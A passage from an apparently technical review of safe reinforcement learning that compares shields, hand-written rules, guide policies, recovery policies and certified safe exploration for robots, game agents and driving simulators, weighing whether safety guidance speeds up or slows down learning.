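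The gain in speed was modest. Guided agents performed better at the start and converged "similarly fast or faster". Krasowski and colleagues attribute the faster convergence partly to the smaller set of actions, but add that unsafe exploration may sometimes teach an unguided agent more about how its environment behaves. A modest gain is consistent with the walkway calculation, because the quadrotor is rewarded at every step according to its distance from the target, so even an agent that performs badly gets useful information from each sample.

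### Experiments with and without a shield

Carr and colleagues chose tasks where learning is much harder. Their six small grid worlds include one where a rover must cross a grid without running out of fuel and one where an agent must reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. In all six, the agent has only partial information, and useful rewards are rare. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, an algorithm that updates its policy from complete episodes. Unshielded agents violated the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of these episodes across the six tasks. Shielded agents never violated it, and they generally learned faster.

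A maze called Obstacle shows how longer episodes help. An untrained agent acting at random crashed into a trap after about 12 steps. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps. The shielded agent therefore received the reward for finishing in its first episodes, while unshielded random agents got a large negative return 95% of the time.

A ratio of episodes overstates the shield's benefit, because the shielded agent collects more samples per episode. A hundred of its episodes contain about 4,700 samples, while a hundred of the unshielded agent's contain about 1,200, so a learning curve plotted against episodes gives the shielded agent nearly four times as much data at the start of training. The benefit is still real, since Carr and colleagues report that shields also helped algorithms trained for a fixed 100,000 steps, although two of these, both based on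 Q-learning, struggled to reach the best policy even with a shield.

The shield's advantage largely depended on how hard the tasks were to learn. When Carr and colleagues let the agents observe their full state, REINFORCE quickly found the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. This fits the objection about the walkway, that a learner able to tell its situations apart learns enough from failure to manage without help. Their shields also kept the agent out of dead ends, states from which it can no longer reach the goal, so they contained knowledge about the task as well as about safety.

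In Evade, the task with the faster robot, the shield barely improved learning. It often didn't restrict the agent, and the actions it did forbid were very unlikely to cause a collision. The shield also didn't direct the agent towards the goal, which was hard to find by chance. A random agent reached it in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it.

Carr and colleagues also tested whether agents still need the shield after it has helped them learn. When they switched it off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the agents then violated the rule in an average of 1,867 training episodes. There were only 27 violations when they instead gradually reduced the probability of applying the shield. The agents apparently need to experience the consequences of a few unsafe choices while the shield still prevents most such choices.

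The earlier experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* gave similarly mixed results. Shielded agents learned faster in two grid worlds, a simulation of a car driving around a block, and the water tank. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield controlled when a submarine surfaced for oxygen and prevented violations, but made no difference to the score.

Part of the gain in the grid worlds came from extra data. The agent could rank up to three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. The agent then updated its estimates for the rejected actions too, so it learned from up to four actions per step. In the larger grid, only the version that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the shortest route. Versions that proposed one action at a time or received penalties learned worse routes. Comparing shielded and unshielded agents in that experiment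 therefore measures more than the effect of forbidding actions.

The most recent of these comparisons, by Pranger and Könighofer, trained PPO agents with and without a mask in two grid worlds, with five runs of each version. In the first, the agent had to cross tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping at each step on them. With mask thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high reward early in training and seldom fell into the lava. The unmasked agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

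In the second grid world, an opponent patrolled the grid. The masked agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unmasked one never learned to avoid capture, even though each capture had a penalty of 1. The mask therefore determined whether the agent learned the task within the training time allowed, and five runs are enough to detect such a large difference. But the conditions were ideal for a mask, because the software generated an exact safety model directly from the environment's code. The method currently works only for small sets of states.

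### Safety rules in Atari games

Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, tested much simpler guides. They wrote rules by hand about what is near the agent, such as "if a car is close and directly above, don't move up". The rules require no model of the environment, but they cover only one step ahead.

They built these rules into ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes its preferred action but occasionally a random one. Their safe ε-greedy method has two versions. In guided exploration, the rules apply only to the random actions. In full guidance, they also apply to the agent's preferred action, and if that action breaks a rule, the agent takes a random safe one instead. If no action is safe, it picks from all actions at random.

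Nikonova and colleagues used five games: Crossroad, a small road-crossing game of their own, and the Atari games Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. The unguided opponent in each was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. In Crossroad they also tested ordinary Q-learning, which stores these estimates in a table. Guided and unguided agents had the same network and settings, and trained for 25,000 episodes. The best scores were:

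| Game | DQN | Guided exploration | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 |

Guided agents died or collided less often than unguided ones in every game. Nikonova and colleagues suggest that the reduction was smaller in some games because of the rules' short horizon. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, an agent sometimes has to plan several moves ahead to avoid being trapped by ghosts.

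Guided agents also needed fewer episodes in every game to match the unguided agent's best score. Nikonova and colleagues show the numbers only in a chart, but describe the improvement as significant throughout. In Crossroad, both guided versions of DQN passed the unguided agent's best score in their first episode. This is weak evidence of faster learning, because the unguided DQN never learned the game and the rules alone were enough to beat its score. The full-guidance scores also measure the behaviour policy, including corrections, rather than the learned policy alone.

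Crossroad and Freeway are similar games, but a collision ends the episode in Crossroad, while play continues in Freeway until a timer runs out. The walkway calculation implies that a mask should help less in Freeway. Among the Atari games, full guidance did improve the best score least in Freeway, by 12% compared with 31% to 45% in the others. This is weak evidence because the unguided agent was already close to the human score of 29.6 in Freeway and had less room to improve.

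Nikonova and colleagues also tested whether a penalty could replace the rules. In a version of Crossroad with a reward of 1 for crossing and 0 otherwise, they gave one unguided agent a negative reward for each collision. It did no better than the guided agents or the DQN without the penalty. So penalizing each failure isn't always enough for a neural network to learn from it efficiently, but this was a single small game in which unguided DQN did badly anyway.

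Nikonova and colleagues say their choice of games is a likely reason for the better scores. They deliberately selected games that an agent can win only by acting safely, so avoiding danger and scoring points mostly require the same behaviour. The same rules might lower the score where the best route passes close to danger or a reward requires taking a risk. The researchers accept this possibility and say they put safety first.

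### Task knowledge on a robot arm

Padalkar's doctoral thesis (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology) applies the idea to physical robots, for which every sample takes time and a collision can break something. His guide is a template that engineers developed to help disabled people control a robot arm. It divides a task into phases, and in each phase translates three input numbers into arm movements and limits how far the arm can go. For pouring a drink, the template keeps the flask upright until it is near the mug, then permits tilting, and always keeps the arm above the table. The learning agent supplies the three numbers in place of the human user.

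In simulation, the robot had to pour two table-tennis balls from a flask into a mug. A collision ended the episode. Padalkar tested agents with and without the template, using either a sparse reward, mostly for success at the end, or a shaped reward that also paid for progress along the way. He trained each combination ten times with two algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and truncated quantile critics (TQC). The approximate number of episodes before the agents learned the task reliably was:

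| Agent | SAC | TQC |
|---|---|---|
| No template, sparse reward | not within 1,400 | not within 1,400 |
| No template, shaped reward | 1,200 | 700 |
| Template, sparse reward | 600 | 1,000 |
| Template, shaped reward | 250 | 250 |

With a shaped reward, the template reduced the number of episodes by a factor of almost five for SAC and almost three for TQC. A typical SAC run without the template had collisions in 12% of its episodes with the sparse reward and 20% with the shaped one, while SAC with the template had hardly any collisions.

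These results can't all be attributed to the template's limits on movement, because the template also reduces the agent's actions from six dimensions to three and specifies how to divide the task into phases. Padalkar didn't test the limits separately. The reward matters about as much as the template. With TQC, the agent with only a shaped reward learned faster than the one with only the template. Unguided TQC agents collided in only 2 to 5% of episodes, but Padalkar explains that in many runs they had learned not to move.

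On a real arm, the agent with the template and shaped reward reached a 100% success rate after an average of 65 episodes, over five training runs. This took about 9,700 steps, or 16 minutes excluding equipment resets, with no collisions or spills. The result shows that a guide can make learning on a physical robot practical, but not how many samples the guide saved, because Padalkar never ran the unguided agent on the robot. He expected the collisions to cause too much wear. The simulated result of 250 episodes isn't a substitute, since it came from a different robot with different training settings.

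A later method in the thesis uses human demonstrations as well as limits on movement, and with it the robot learned to assemble an electrical connector in 45 episodes on average. Padalkar also tested this method in a simulated task where a robot had to pass through a narrow gap and avoid an obstacle. A competing method had safety filters that prevented every collision with the walls and kept the robot out of the forbidden zone, but it still learned unreliably because random exploration often left the robot stuck at the gap. Padalkar's method explores less where the human demonstrators moved similarly, and its robot got through the gap from the first episode.

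## The case that guidance saves samples: trained guides and human takeovers

A rule only helps if somebody can describe the danger in advance, and Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* that it is hard to write rules for every dangerous situation. They compared two ways of deciding when an expert should take the wheel from a learning driver in a simulator. When the expert took over whenever the car got too close to another vehicle or to the edge of the road, learners later completed 57% of their test drives. Learners completed 85% if the expert had instead taken over whenever it would have been unlikely to choose the learner's action itself.

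A guide that doesn't rely on rules might be a person, a policy trained in a simulator, or an estimate of risk based on earlier accidents. Such guides make it harder to tell why an agent learns faster. A mask that forbids stepping off the walkway contains only knowledge about safety, but an expert driver also knows how to reach the destination, so an agent may learn quickly from the expert because it was shown the solution.

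### A guide that doesn't know the goal

Yang and colleagues separate knowledge of safety from knowledge of the task in their method, SaGui (short for "safe guide"). They train the guide in a simulator or laboratory, where accidents are acceptable. The guide observes the hazards but not the goal, and it never receives the task's reward. A second policy, the student, then learns the task in the real environment, where it must stay within a cost budget from the start.

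A guide trained only to stay within its safety budget could stand still, and the student would learn little from it. Yang and colleagues therefore reward the guide for the distance it moves in each step, with an added bonus for entropy, and train it with SAC-Lagrangian. A robot can also earn the movement reward by driving back and forth over one spot without exploring. They acknowledge this, but in practice guides with the movement reward covered more ground than guides that only maximised entropy.

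They also prove that a guide that stays within its budget in the simulator will also stay within budget in the real task. The proof assumes that the real budget is at least as large, that the available actions are the same, and that the information hidden from the guide, such as the goal's position, doesn't affect future costs. It doesn't cover hazards that behave differently outside the simulator.

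The student learns with SAC-Lagrangian too, and its price on cost, λ, also determines how much extra reward it gets for acting like the guide:

$$r'_t = r_t + \lambda \log \frac{\pi_{\text{guide}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here *r_t* is the task reward. The logarithm is positive for actions that the guide is more likely than the student to take, and negative for those it is less likely to take. Its average over the student's actions is at most zero, and equals zero only when the two policies are identical.

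Suppose a guide on the walkway goes forward with probability 0.7, waits with probability 0.28 and steps off each side with probability 0.01. An untrained student takes each of these four actions with probability 0.25. With λ = 1, the student's extra reward is ln(0.7/0.25) = 1.03 for going forward and ln(0.01/0.25) = −3.22 for stepping left. The student gets information about danger at every step without having to fall. Once the student is safe, λ decreases to reduce the guide's influence. With the same probabilities and λ = 0.1, these extra rewards would be 0.10 and −0.32.

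This extra reward shapes what the student learns, but it doesn't stop an untrained student from taking dangerous actions, so SaGui also lets the guide act, in one of two ways. In control-switch, the student starts each episode, and the guide takes over after the first cost and finishes the episode. In linear-decay, the guide chooses every action at first, and its share shrinks steadily during training.

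Control-switch can't prevent the first unsafe interaction in an episode. It would be useless on the original walkway, because the first fall ends the episode before the guide can act. It suits tasks that allow several unsafe interactions per episode, as long as the guide can stay within the limit after the first one. Yang and colleagues trained their guide with this in mind.

When the guide acts, the student has to learn from data that another policy collected. SaGui stores the two policies' samples separately and draws from the student's with probability 0.75. It also weights each sample by how likely the student would have been to take the same action:

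$$w = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{behaviour}}(a \mid s)},\; 0.1\right),\; 2\right)$$

The student's own samples have a weight of 1. If the guide takes an action with probability 0.7 and the student would have taken it with probability 0.02, the ratio is about 0.03, which SaGui raises to 0.1. If the student is three times as likely as the guide to take an action, the weight is 2 instead of 3. These limits stop a few samples with extreme ratios from dominating an update.

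### Results on three navigation tasks

Yang and colleagues tested SaGui on the three Safety Gym tasks where constrained learners starting from scratch had exceeded the budget. In each task a robot drives to a goal and senses only the relative positions of nearby objects. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and every unsafe interaction has a cost of 1.

| Task | Robot | Layout | Budget per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
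| Static | Point | One hazard, always in the same place, as is the goal | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | Four hazards and four vases in fixed places, new goal each episode | 8 |
| Dynamic | Point | Eight hazards, a vase and a goal, all in new places each episode | 25 |

The comparison included SAC-Lagrangian and CPO trained from scratch, as well as pre-trained versions of both. The pre-trained versions first learned to move around safely, much like the guide, and then continued training on the target task. The last baseline was Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), which Peng and colleagues had developed for driving. EGPO's expert had a large advantage over SaGui's guide because it had already learned the target task.

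Over ten seeds, only control-switch SaGui and EGPO kept the behaviour policy's average cost within the budget throughout training on all three tasks. An earlier workshop paper by Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the slightly weaker claim that the method "almost completely prevents" violations.

EGPO's behaviour policy had a high return from the start because the expert could already do the task. SaGui quickly reached a similar return, although its guide had never observed a goal. SaGui was the only method whose target policy became safe and high-performing in all three tasks. EGPO's target policy didn't become safe, so the agent might still have needed its expert after training.

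Pre-training gave the agents much the same experience as SaGui's guide but didn't keep them safe. It improved CPO a lot on Static, but otherwise the pre-trained agents did no better than those that started from scratch, and sometimes worse. Yang and colleagues suspect that an agent trained to maximise one reward adapts poorly to another. The difficulty was most visible in SAC-Lagrangian, because it began the new task with value estimates learned for the movement reward. SaGui avoids this by leaving the guide unchanged and training a new policy for the task.

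SaGui's results therefore support the claim that a guide can save samples compared with constrained learners, if the guide's own training isn't counted. The comparison with SAC-Lagrangian is the most informative, because SaGui uses the same underlying algorithm. But Yang and colleagues didn't test an unconstrained learner, which might have learned to reach the goal sooner than any of their methods because it ignored the hazards.

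### Takeovers and imitation

SaGui combines a guide that moves around a lot, a reward for imitation, and takeovers. Yang and colleagues changed these parts one at a time on the Static task.

When the student collected all the data itself and was still rewarded for imitating the guide, it reached a safe target policy about as well as with the full method, but it exceeded the budget early in training. This suggests that the takeovers kept early training safe on this task, and that any saving in samples probably came from the imitation reward.

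SaGui's student also improved faster when the weight on the imitation reward depended on the student's own safety than when the weight was fixed or decreased on a schedule, though it was equally safe in all three cases. A fixed weight keeps rewarding the student for imitating a policy that wasn't trained for the goal, even after the student has learned to be safe. A schedule may remove the guide's influence too early or too late.

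The guide's exploration also affected how quickly students learned. Students needed fewer samples to find a good policy if their guide had been rewarded for moving than if it had only maximised entropy. Both guides were safe, so this difference came from where the guides went. A designer who judges guides only by their safety could easily choose one whose students need more samples.

When the guide collected all the data, training was safe, but the student didn't learn a safe policy that performed well. This guide had no information about the goal, so its data contained little about how to reach it. The student also never acted on its own policy during training, so it couldn't correct its mistakes. Linear-decay had a similar problem because the guide chose most of the actions early in training. On the two harder tasks, it learned a worse target policy than control-switch and failed to keep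 the behaviour policy safe.

Except for the linear-decay result, these comparisons come from the easiest of the three tasks, which has a single hazard in a fixed place. A student can learn to avoid that hazard after a few mistakes. Takeovers might speed up learning more in tasks where mistakes are more frequent or harder to learn from.

### An expert that already knows the task

Peng and colleagues trained driving agents in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and warning triangles. Each agent controls steering, acceleration and braking. It earns reward for progress along the road and a bonus of 20 for reaching the destination, and each collision has a cost of 1. The researchers trained the agents on 100 road scenes and tested them on 50 others.

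In EGPO, an expert policy checks each of the learner's actions before the car carries it out. The action goes ahead if the expert would have chosen it with at least a threshold probability. Otherwise, the expert acts instead. With the earlier walkway guide and a threshold of 0.05, the learner could go forward or wait. If it tried to step off, the guide would choose for it, and would itself step off 2% of the time. Training can therefore be only about as safe as the expert. Peng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of failures that is proportional to the expert's failure rate. A higher threshold lowers this limit but leaves the learner less freedom, and in their tests the learner's performance declined as the threshold rose above 0.05.

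Takeovers also give the learner an incentive to drive dangerously, because it receives the reward that the expert earns after taking the wheel. EGPO prevents this by setting a separate limit on takeovers. Without this limit, the learner drove straight toward the edge of the road and completed none of its test drives.

The learner trains on both its own driving and the expert's. Where the expert took over, an extra term in training raises the estimated value of the expert's actions and lowers that of the actions the learner would have taken. This keeps the learner from overrating actions it has never tried in those situations.

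Each learner that trained by driving had about 200,000 steps, and each method had five seeds. The imitation and offline learners instead used 250,000 steps recorded by the expert. All were then tested without help:

| Driver | Test drives completed | Collision cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| EGPO without the task reward | 79% | 0.43 |
| Offline learning from the expert's data | 72% | 0.24 |
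| SAC with a penalty for collisions | 68% | 8.68 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 65% | 2.21 |
| Plain imitation of the expert | 57% | 0.13 |

During training, EGPO's collision cost was close to zero, and it completed more test drives than any unguided learner with the same number of samples. However, its guide could already complete 86% of the drives, after advance training with very large batches and a modified reward. EGPO completed 79% even when Peng and colleagues set the task reward to zero, leaving only the guide's interventions to learn from. What it learned from the guide about the task can therefore explain most of its driving ability, and the experiment doesn't show how much came from avoiding danger.

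The expert's data alone weren't enough to match EGPO. Offline learning reached 72% and plain imitation 57%, even though both used more samples from the expert than EGPO used in total. This agrees with the SaGui experiment in which a student failed to learn well from the guide's data alone. An agent that copies recorded driving never sees the consequences of its own errors, whereas an EGPO learner makes its own errors and the expert then shows it how to recover.

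Low collision costs can also be misleading. The imitating driver had the lowest cost in the table but averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO. Slow driving reduces collisions but also helps explain why this driver completed so few drives.

EGPO's drivers were reasonably safe on their own, but its target policy was not safe in Yang and colleagues' navigation tests. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues adapted the method. They let the expert take over only after an unsafe action, and they replaced the limit on takeovers with their cost budget. EGPO's drivers failed completely without a limit on takeovers, so the poor navigation result may not apply to the original version.

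A person can take the expert's place. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) describes a method that learns from a human supervisor's interventions and brief demonstrations, and likewise limits how often the learner relies on the human. In simulated driving, it learned with few samples and was safer during training than reinforcement and imitation learning baselines. But its agents drove more conservatively than unguided ones. The supervisors usually slowed the car to get it out of trouble, and the agents picked this up as a general driving style, driving slowly and yielding often at intersections.

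### Recovery policies

A guide can also take over before anything goes wrong without knowing the task at all. In the method by Thananjeyan and colleagues, one policy pursues the task and ignores safety. A second, the recovery policy, only tries to reduce risk. A learned estimate of risk determines which of them acts:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\, \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[ Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) \right]$$

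The cost *c_t* is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The factor γ is below 1, so distant danger counts less. If the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. One of the navigation tasks used γ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. If the estimate is accurate, a collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of 0.8⁵ = 0.33, so the recovery policy takes over. If the collision is six steps away, the risk is 0.26 and the task policy keeps control. Unlike control-switch, this method works in tasks where the first violation ends the episode.

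The agent can't estimate risk without examples of failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these beforehand, for example by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. They used 8,000 samples with 455 violations for one navigation task, 20,000 with 3,466 violations for a maze that the agent sees only through images, and 6,000 with 649 violations for their surgical robot. The method did much worse without these examples, but in the task of lifting a block from among others, 1,000 samples worked about as well as 20,000. The smaller set contained only about 18 violations if they were equally common in both sets.

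When the recovery policy acts, the method records the action the task policy proposed, together with what actually happened. The task policy therefore learns what its proposals lead to while the guide is in place. When Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded the executed actions instead, the agent rarely completed its task. SaGui addresses the same problem by recording the guide's action and adjusting the sample's weight.

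The experiments on the six simulated tasks are among the few that compare this kind of guide with an unconstrained learner. They also covered five other methods, which penalised violations in various ways. Four of these estimated risk from the same collected examples, so the recovery method's advantage over them came from how it used the estimate. Its advantage over the unconstrained learner also includes the benefit of the extra data.

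The recovery method succeeded about as often as its best competitor, or more often, on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, lifting a block while a second robot arm moved through the workspace, it was safer but succeeded less often. Thananjeyan and colleagues explain that the other methods generally completed a similar number of tasks but violated constraints far more often. The recovery method's much higher ratio of successes to violations therefore came mainly from fewer violations, and the difference in learning speed was much smaller.

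The reward curves are more favourable to the recovery method, which generally reached better solutions sooner on five of the six tasks. The curves include only episodes without violations, to avoid penalising the less safe methods for failures.

On the surgical robot, the agent had to bring an instrument to within 2 mm of a target, from either of two starting positions, without touching obstacles. The unconstrained learner never made progress from the harder starting position, while the recovery method learned the task with fewer violations. This result fits the earlier argument about longer episodes, although it comes from only three runs of each method.

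The recovery method's remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. In the block-lifting task without the moving arm, more than 95% of them happened after the recovery policy had taken over, so the agent had detected the danger but couldn't escape it. On the surgical robot, none happened after a takeover, so the risk estimate had missed the danger. A better recovery policy would therefore help only in the block-lifting task. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the agent could call a human when it detects danger but can't escape.

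### Savings of more than tenfold

In Fan and Li (2019), *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*, the guide is an estimate of safety that the agent builds while it learns. The estimate changes which actions the agent prefers, and no second policy takes over.

A neural network first predicts the total future safety cost of each action, with the sign reversed so that a higher value is safer. A Gaussian process then predicts how much this value will rise or fall in the next step. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that bases predictions on similar past cases and is less certain where it has few of them. From its prediction μ and its uncertainty σ, the method calculates a cautious estimate of the change, *l* = μ − βσ, and trains the policy to choose the action that maximises

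$$Q(s,a) - M \max\left(0,\, -l(s,a)\right) + e^{-l(s,a)^2}$$

*Q* is the expected future reward and *M* is a large constant. If the model predicts an improvement of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and β is 2, then *l* is 0.3 and there is no penalty. With the same prediction but an uncertainty of 0.4, *l* is −0.3 and the penalty is 0.3*M*. The last term favours actions that are only just safe enough, so that the agent also tries actions that improve the model. The method penalises risky actions but doesn't forbid them, so it can't rule out accidents.

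Future cost depends on how the agent behaves, so an estimate made for an early policy becomes inaccurate as the policy changes. Fan and Li compared their method with a version whose Gaussian process stayed fixed after the start of training. The two did equally well at first, but then the fixed version's reward dropped and it had more accidents.

Fan and Li compared their method with DDPG, the standard algorithm it builds on, in two simulated tasks. One was to swing up a pendulum and balance it, and the other was to make a two-legged model called the half-cheetah run as fast as possible without falling. Their savings are similar in size to one from a small trial by Peng and colleagues, in which a human supervised an EGPO driver on a single map:

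| Task | Guide | Steps with guide | Steps without guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on one map | Human supervisor | 15,000 | 185,000 |
| Pendulum | Safety estimate | 40,000 | 500,000 |
| Half-cheetah | Safety estimate | 50,000 | 700,000 |

The guided agents needed 12 to 14 times fewer steps to reach about the same performance. In the driving trial, this cut the driving time from about ten hours to 50 minutes, estimated from the rate of 200,000 steps in 11 hours that Peng and colleagues give for their main experiment. The guided agents were also safer. Swinging through the lowest point counted as an accident for the pendulum, and the guided pendulum never did this during training. The guided half-cheetah fell less often than the unguided one.

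The guidance in these experiments also helped with the task itself, so these figures don't show that avoiding danger makes learning twelve times faster. The human supervisor could already drive, and completed part of the task at each takeover. In the pendulum task, the safety cost was the reward with its sign reversed, so behaving safely was the same as performing well, and the guide gave the agent a second estimate of its performance.

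The half-cheetah provides stronger evidence. Its reward was mainly for speed, and its safety cost depended on how much its body rotated, because rotation makes a fall more likely. The guided and unguided agents received the same recorded run of 1,000 steps, so the recording alone can't explain the difference between them. Fan and Li also tried recordings of different quality. One had a return of 4,985, slightly above the 4,977 that unguided DDPG reached after 700,000 steps, so an agent that starts with it doesn't have to discover how to run. The guided agent stayed safe with both recordings, but the better one led to a policy closer to optimal and more consistent results.

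The choice of threshold may also make the savings look large. Fan and Li measured how soon the guided agent matched the level DDPG reached late in training. Learning curves often flatten by then, so a lower threshold could give a much smaller ratio.

Finally, the unguided half-cheetah never received the safety cost. It had to learn from its speed alone that it should keep its body steady, while the guided agent got a separate signal about steadiness at every step. A constrained learner that received the same signal might have closed part of the gap without a guide.

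## The case that staying safe costs samples

Most of the guides described so far had their safety knowledge before live training began. A planetary rover on unfamiliar ground has no such guide. If it must never enter an unsafe state, it has to establish that each new place is safe before going there. This takes samples that a less constrained agent can use to learn its task, so on this view strict safety slows learning.

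### Why certainty takes samples

As Vignola and colleagues pointed out, nobody can certify safety without prior assumptions. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, give the example of safety that changes abruptly from one state to the next, in which case even a thousand safe states are no evidence that the one beside them is safe. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an agent also can't make its first move unless it knows of a safe action. Finally, the agent needs some notion of similarity, so that a measurement in one place is evidence about another. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) describes this reliance on similarity as common to its own method and several earlier ones.

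States tend to be less alike the farther apart they are, so the most useful evidence about an unvisited state comes from nearby states. To gather it, the agent has to travel to the edge of the region it has already certified as safe and take measurements there, repeating them if they are noisy. The best rewards may lie outside that region. Until a cautious agent has certified a route to them, it collects less reward than an agent that ignores safety and can go straight there.

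The weakest premise in this argument is that an agent gets evidence about safety only from the states it visits. In one of Wachi and Sui's simulations, the agent could also observe the safety of neighbouring cells, as a robot with a camera might. An agent that can see further needs fewer steps to prove that states are safe.

### How a safe set grows

Several algorithms put this kind of caution into practice by expanding a safe set. They assume that a safety function *g* gives each state a number, and that a state is safe if its number is at least a threshold *h*. For a rover, *g* might be the slope of the ground with its sign reversed, so that steeper ground scores lower. The agent doesn't know *g*, but it knows a limit *L* on how much *g* can change per unit of distance. It then works as follows:

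1. The agent starts in a small set of states that its designer knows to be safe.
2. After each measurement, it updates a confidence interval for the safety of each state, with a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u*. It keeps only the overlap with earlier intervals, so the bounds never loosen.
3. A state *s* passes the safety test if some state *s′* in the current safe set satisfies *l*(*s′*) − *L* · *d*(*s*, *s′*) ≥ *h*, where *d* is the distance between the two.
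4. The agent adds *s* to the safe set only if it can get there in one step from the set and can return through states that have also passed the test.
5. It travels within the safe set to a state where a measurement might enlarge the set, choosing the one it is most uncertain about. It takes a measurement there and goes back to step 2.

Suppose a cell has a lower bound of 0.3, the threshold is 0 and *L* is 0.1 per cell. A cell three away has a safety value of at least 0.3 − 3 × 0.1 = 0, so it passes. A cell four away might be as low as −0.1, so it fails. The agent can't jump to the third cell, because step 4 lets the set grow by only one cell in each direction per update.

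The return check in step 4 matters where safe states are traps. A rover might drive safely down into a crater and then find every way out too steep. The check also requires prior knowledge of where each action leads. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) presents an algorithm that works without this knowledge, again by assuming gradual change, and is designed to keep the number of exploring actions low.

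Noise makes certification much slower. Suppose the true safety value of a cell is 0.15, each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent uses an interval of two standard errors on each side of the average. If the average equals the true value, the lower bound is −0.05 after one measurement and 0.05 after four. Certifying the next cell requires a lower bound of 0.1, which takes 16 measurements. If the agent must do this in ten such cells in a row, it needs 160 steps to cover a distance that an agent that ignores safety covers in 10.

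Sometimes an agent that must certify each cell as safe before entering it can't reach the reward with any number of samples. Every cell of the walkway from the earlier sections lies next to a fatal drop. Since safety changes by at most *L* per cell, a cell beside a fatal one must be less than *L* above the threshold, so the lower bound on its safety can never certify any neighbour, including the safe cell ahead. The agent would stay in the first cell forever, while even a random agent would eventually find the reward. Smaller cells could solve this, because safety would change less between neighbours, but the agent would then have more cells to certify.

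*L* also affects speed. If *L* were 0.3 in the example above, the agent could certify only adjacent cells from a lower bound of 0.3. Setting *L* below the true rate of change lets the agent certify more cells per measurement, but some of them may be unsafe.

### SafeMDP and the price of a guarantee

Turchetta and colleagues built this procedure into an algorithm called SafeMDP. It models safety with a Gaussian process, the statistical model that Fan and Li used in their safety estimate. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state that a method of this kind could certify to within an accuracy of ε. It has done so by the time the number of measurements *t* satisfies

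$$\frac{t}{\beta_t\, \Gamma_t} \;\ge\; \frac{C\, |R|}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here |*R*| is the number of states in the largest region the agent could safely reach, *C* is a constant that depends on the noise, and β_t sets the width of the confidence intervals. Γ_t is the most information that *t* measurements can provide about the safety function, and is larger if safety can change rapidly from place to place. Halving ε therefore requires at least four times as many measurements. Turchetta and colleagues point out that an agent with less prior knowledge also needs more measurements, because it has to be more careful.

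The formula counts measurements, not steps. SafeMDP always goes to the most uncertain useful state, which may be on the far side of the safe set, so the agent typically takes many more steps than measurements. Wachi and Sui allow for this in a similar theorem by multiplying the right-hand side by the environment's diameter, the expected number of steps between the two states furthest apart.

The guarantee also requires very wide intervals. With δ = 0.05, Turchetta and colleagues' formula for β_t implies that after 100 measurements the intervals extend more than 300 standard deviations on each side of the estimate. They explain that each step beyond known safe ground uses up part of the permitted chance of failure. In their experiment they instead fixed β_t at 2, so the intervals extend only about 1.4 standard deviations on each side. A normally distributed value falls below such an interval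 about 8% of the time, so the agent in the experiment is much less cautious than the one in the theorem.

In that experiment, a simulated rover explored 120 by 70 metres of real Martian terrain, divided into one-metre cells. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but Turchetta and colleagues set the safety threshold at 25 to leave a margin. The area included a hill that the rover couldn't climb and a crater that it couldn't leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach, without an unsafe action. Another version was just as safe but took measurements wherever it was most uncertain, even where they couldn't enlarge the safe set, and it covered only a small part of the area in as many iterations. Safe agents can therefore differ greatly in how many samples they need, so the slowness of one safe agent doesn't prove that safety itself requires more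 samples.

### Certifying first and collecting rewards later

SafeMDP maps the safe region but doesn't seek rewards. Wachi and Sui's algorithm, SNO-MDP, adds a second phase for that. The agent first expands its safe set, then looks for rewards inside it. In the second phase, it assumes each state's reward is at the top of its confidence interval, which encourages it to visit states it knows little about. Wachi and Sui prove that the resulting policy is close to the best one within the region the agent could certify as safe. The guarantee doesn't account for rewards that can be reached only through states the agent can't certify.

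They acknowledge that certifying the whole region often takes many iterations and loses reward. They therefore added a check that ends the first phase once further certification can't lead to a better policy. A practical version of this check also accounts for how likely each uncertain state is to prove safe, but it lacks the reward guarantee.

They tested these versions on another piece of Martian terrain, a grid of 40 by 30 cells with randomly generated rewards. The results are a share of the reward that an agent would earn if it knew all the safety values and rewards in advance:

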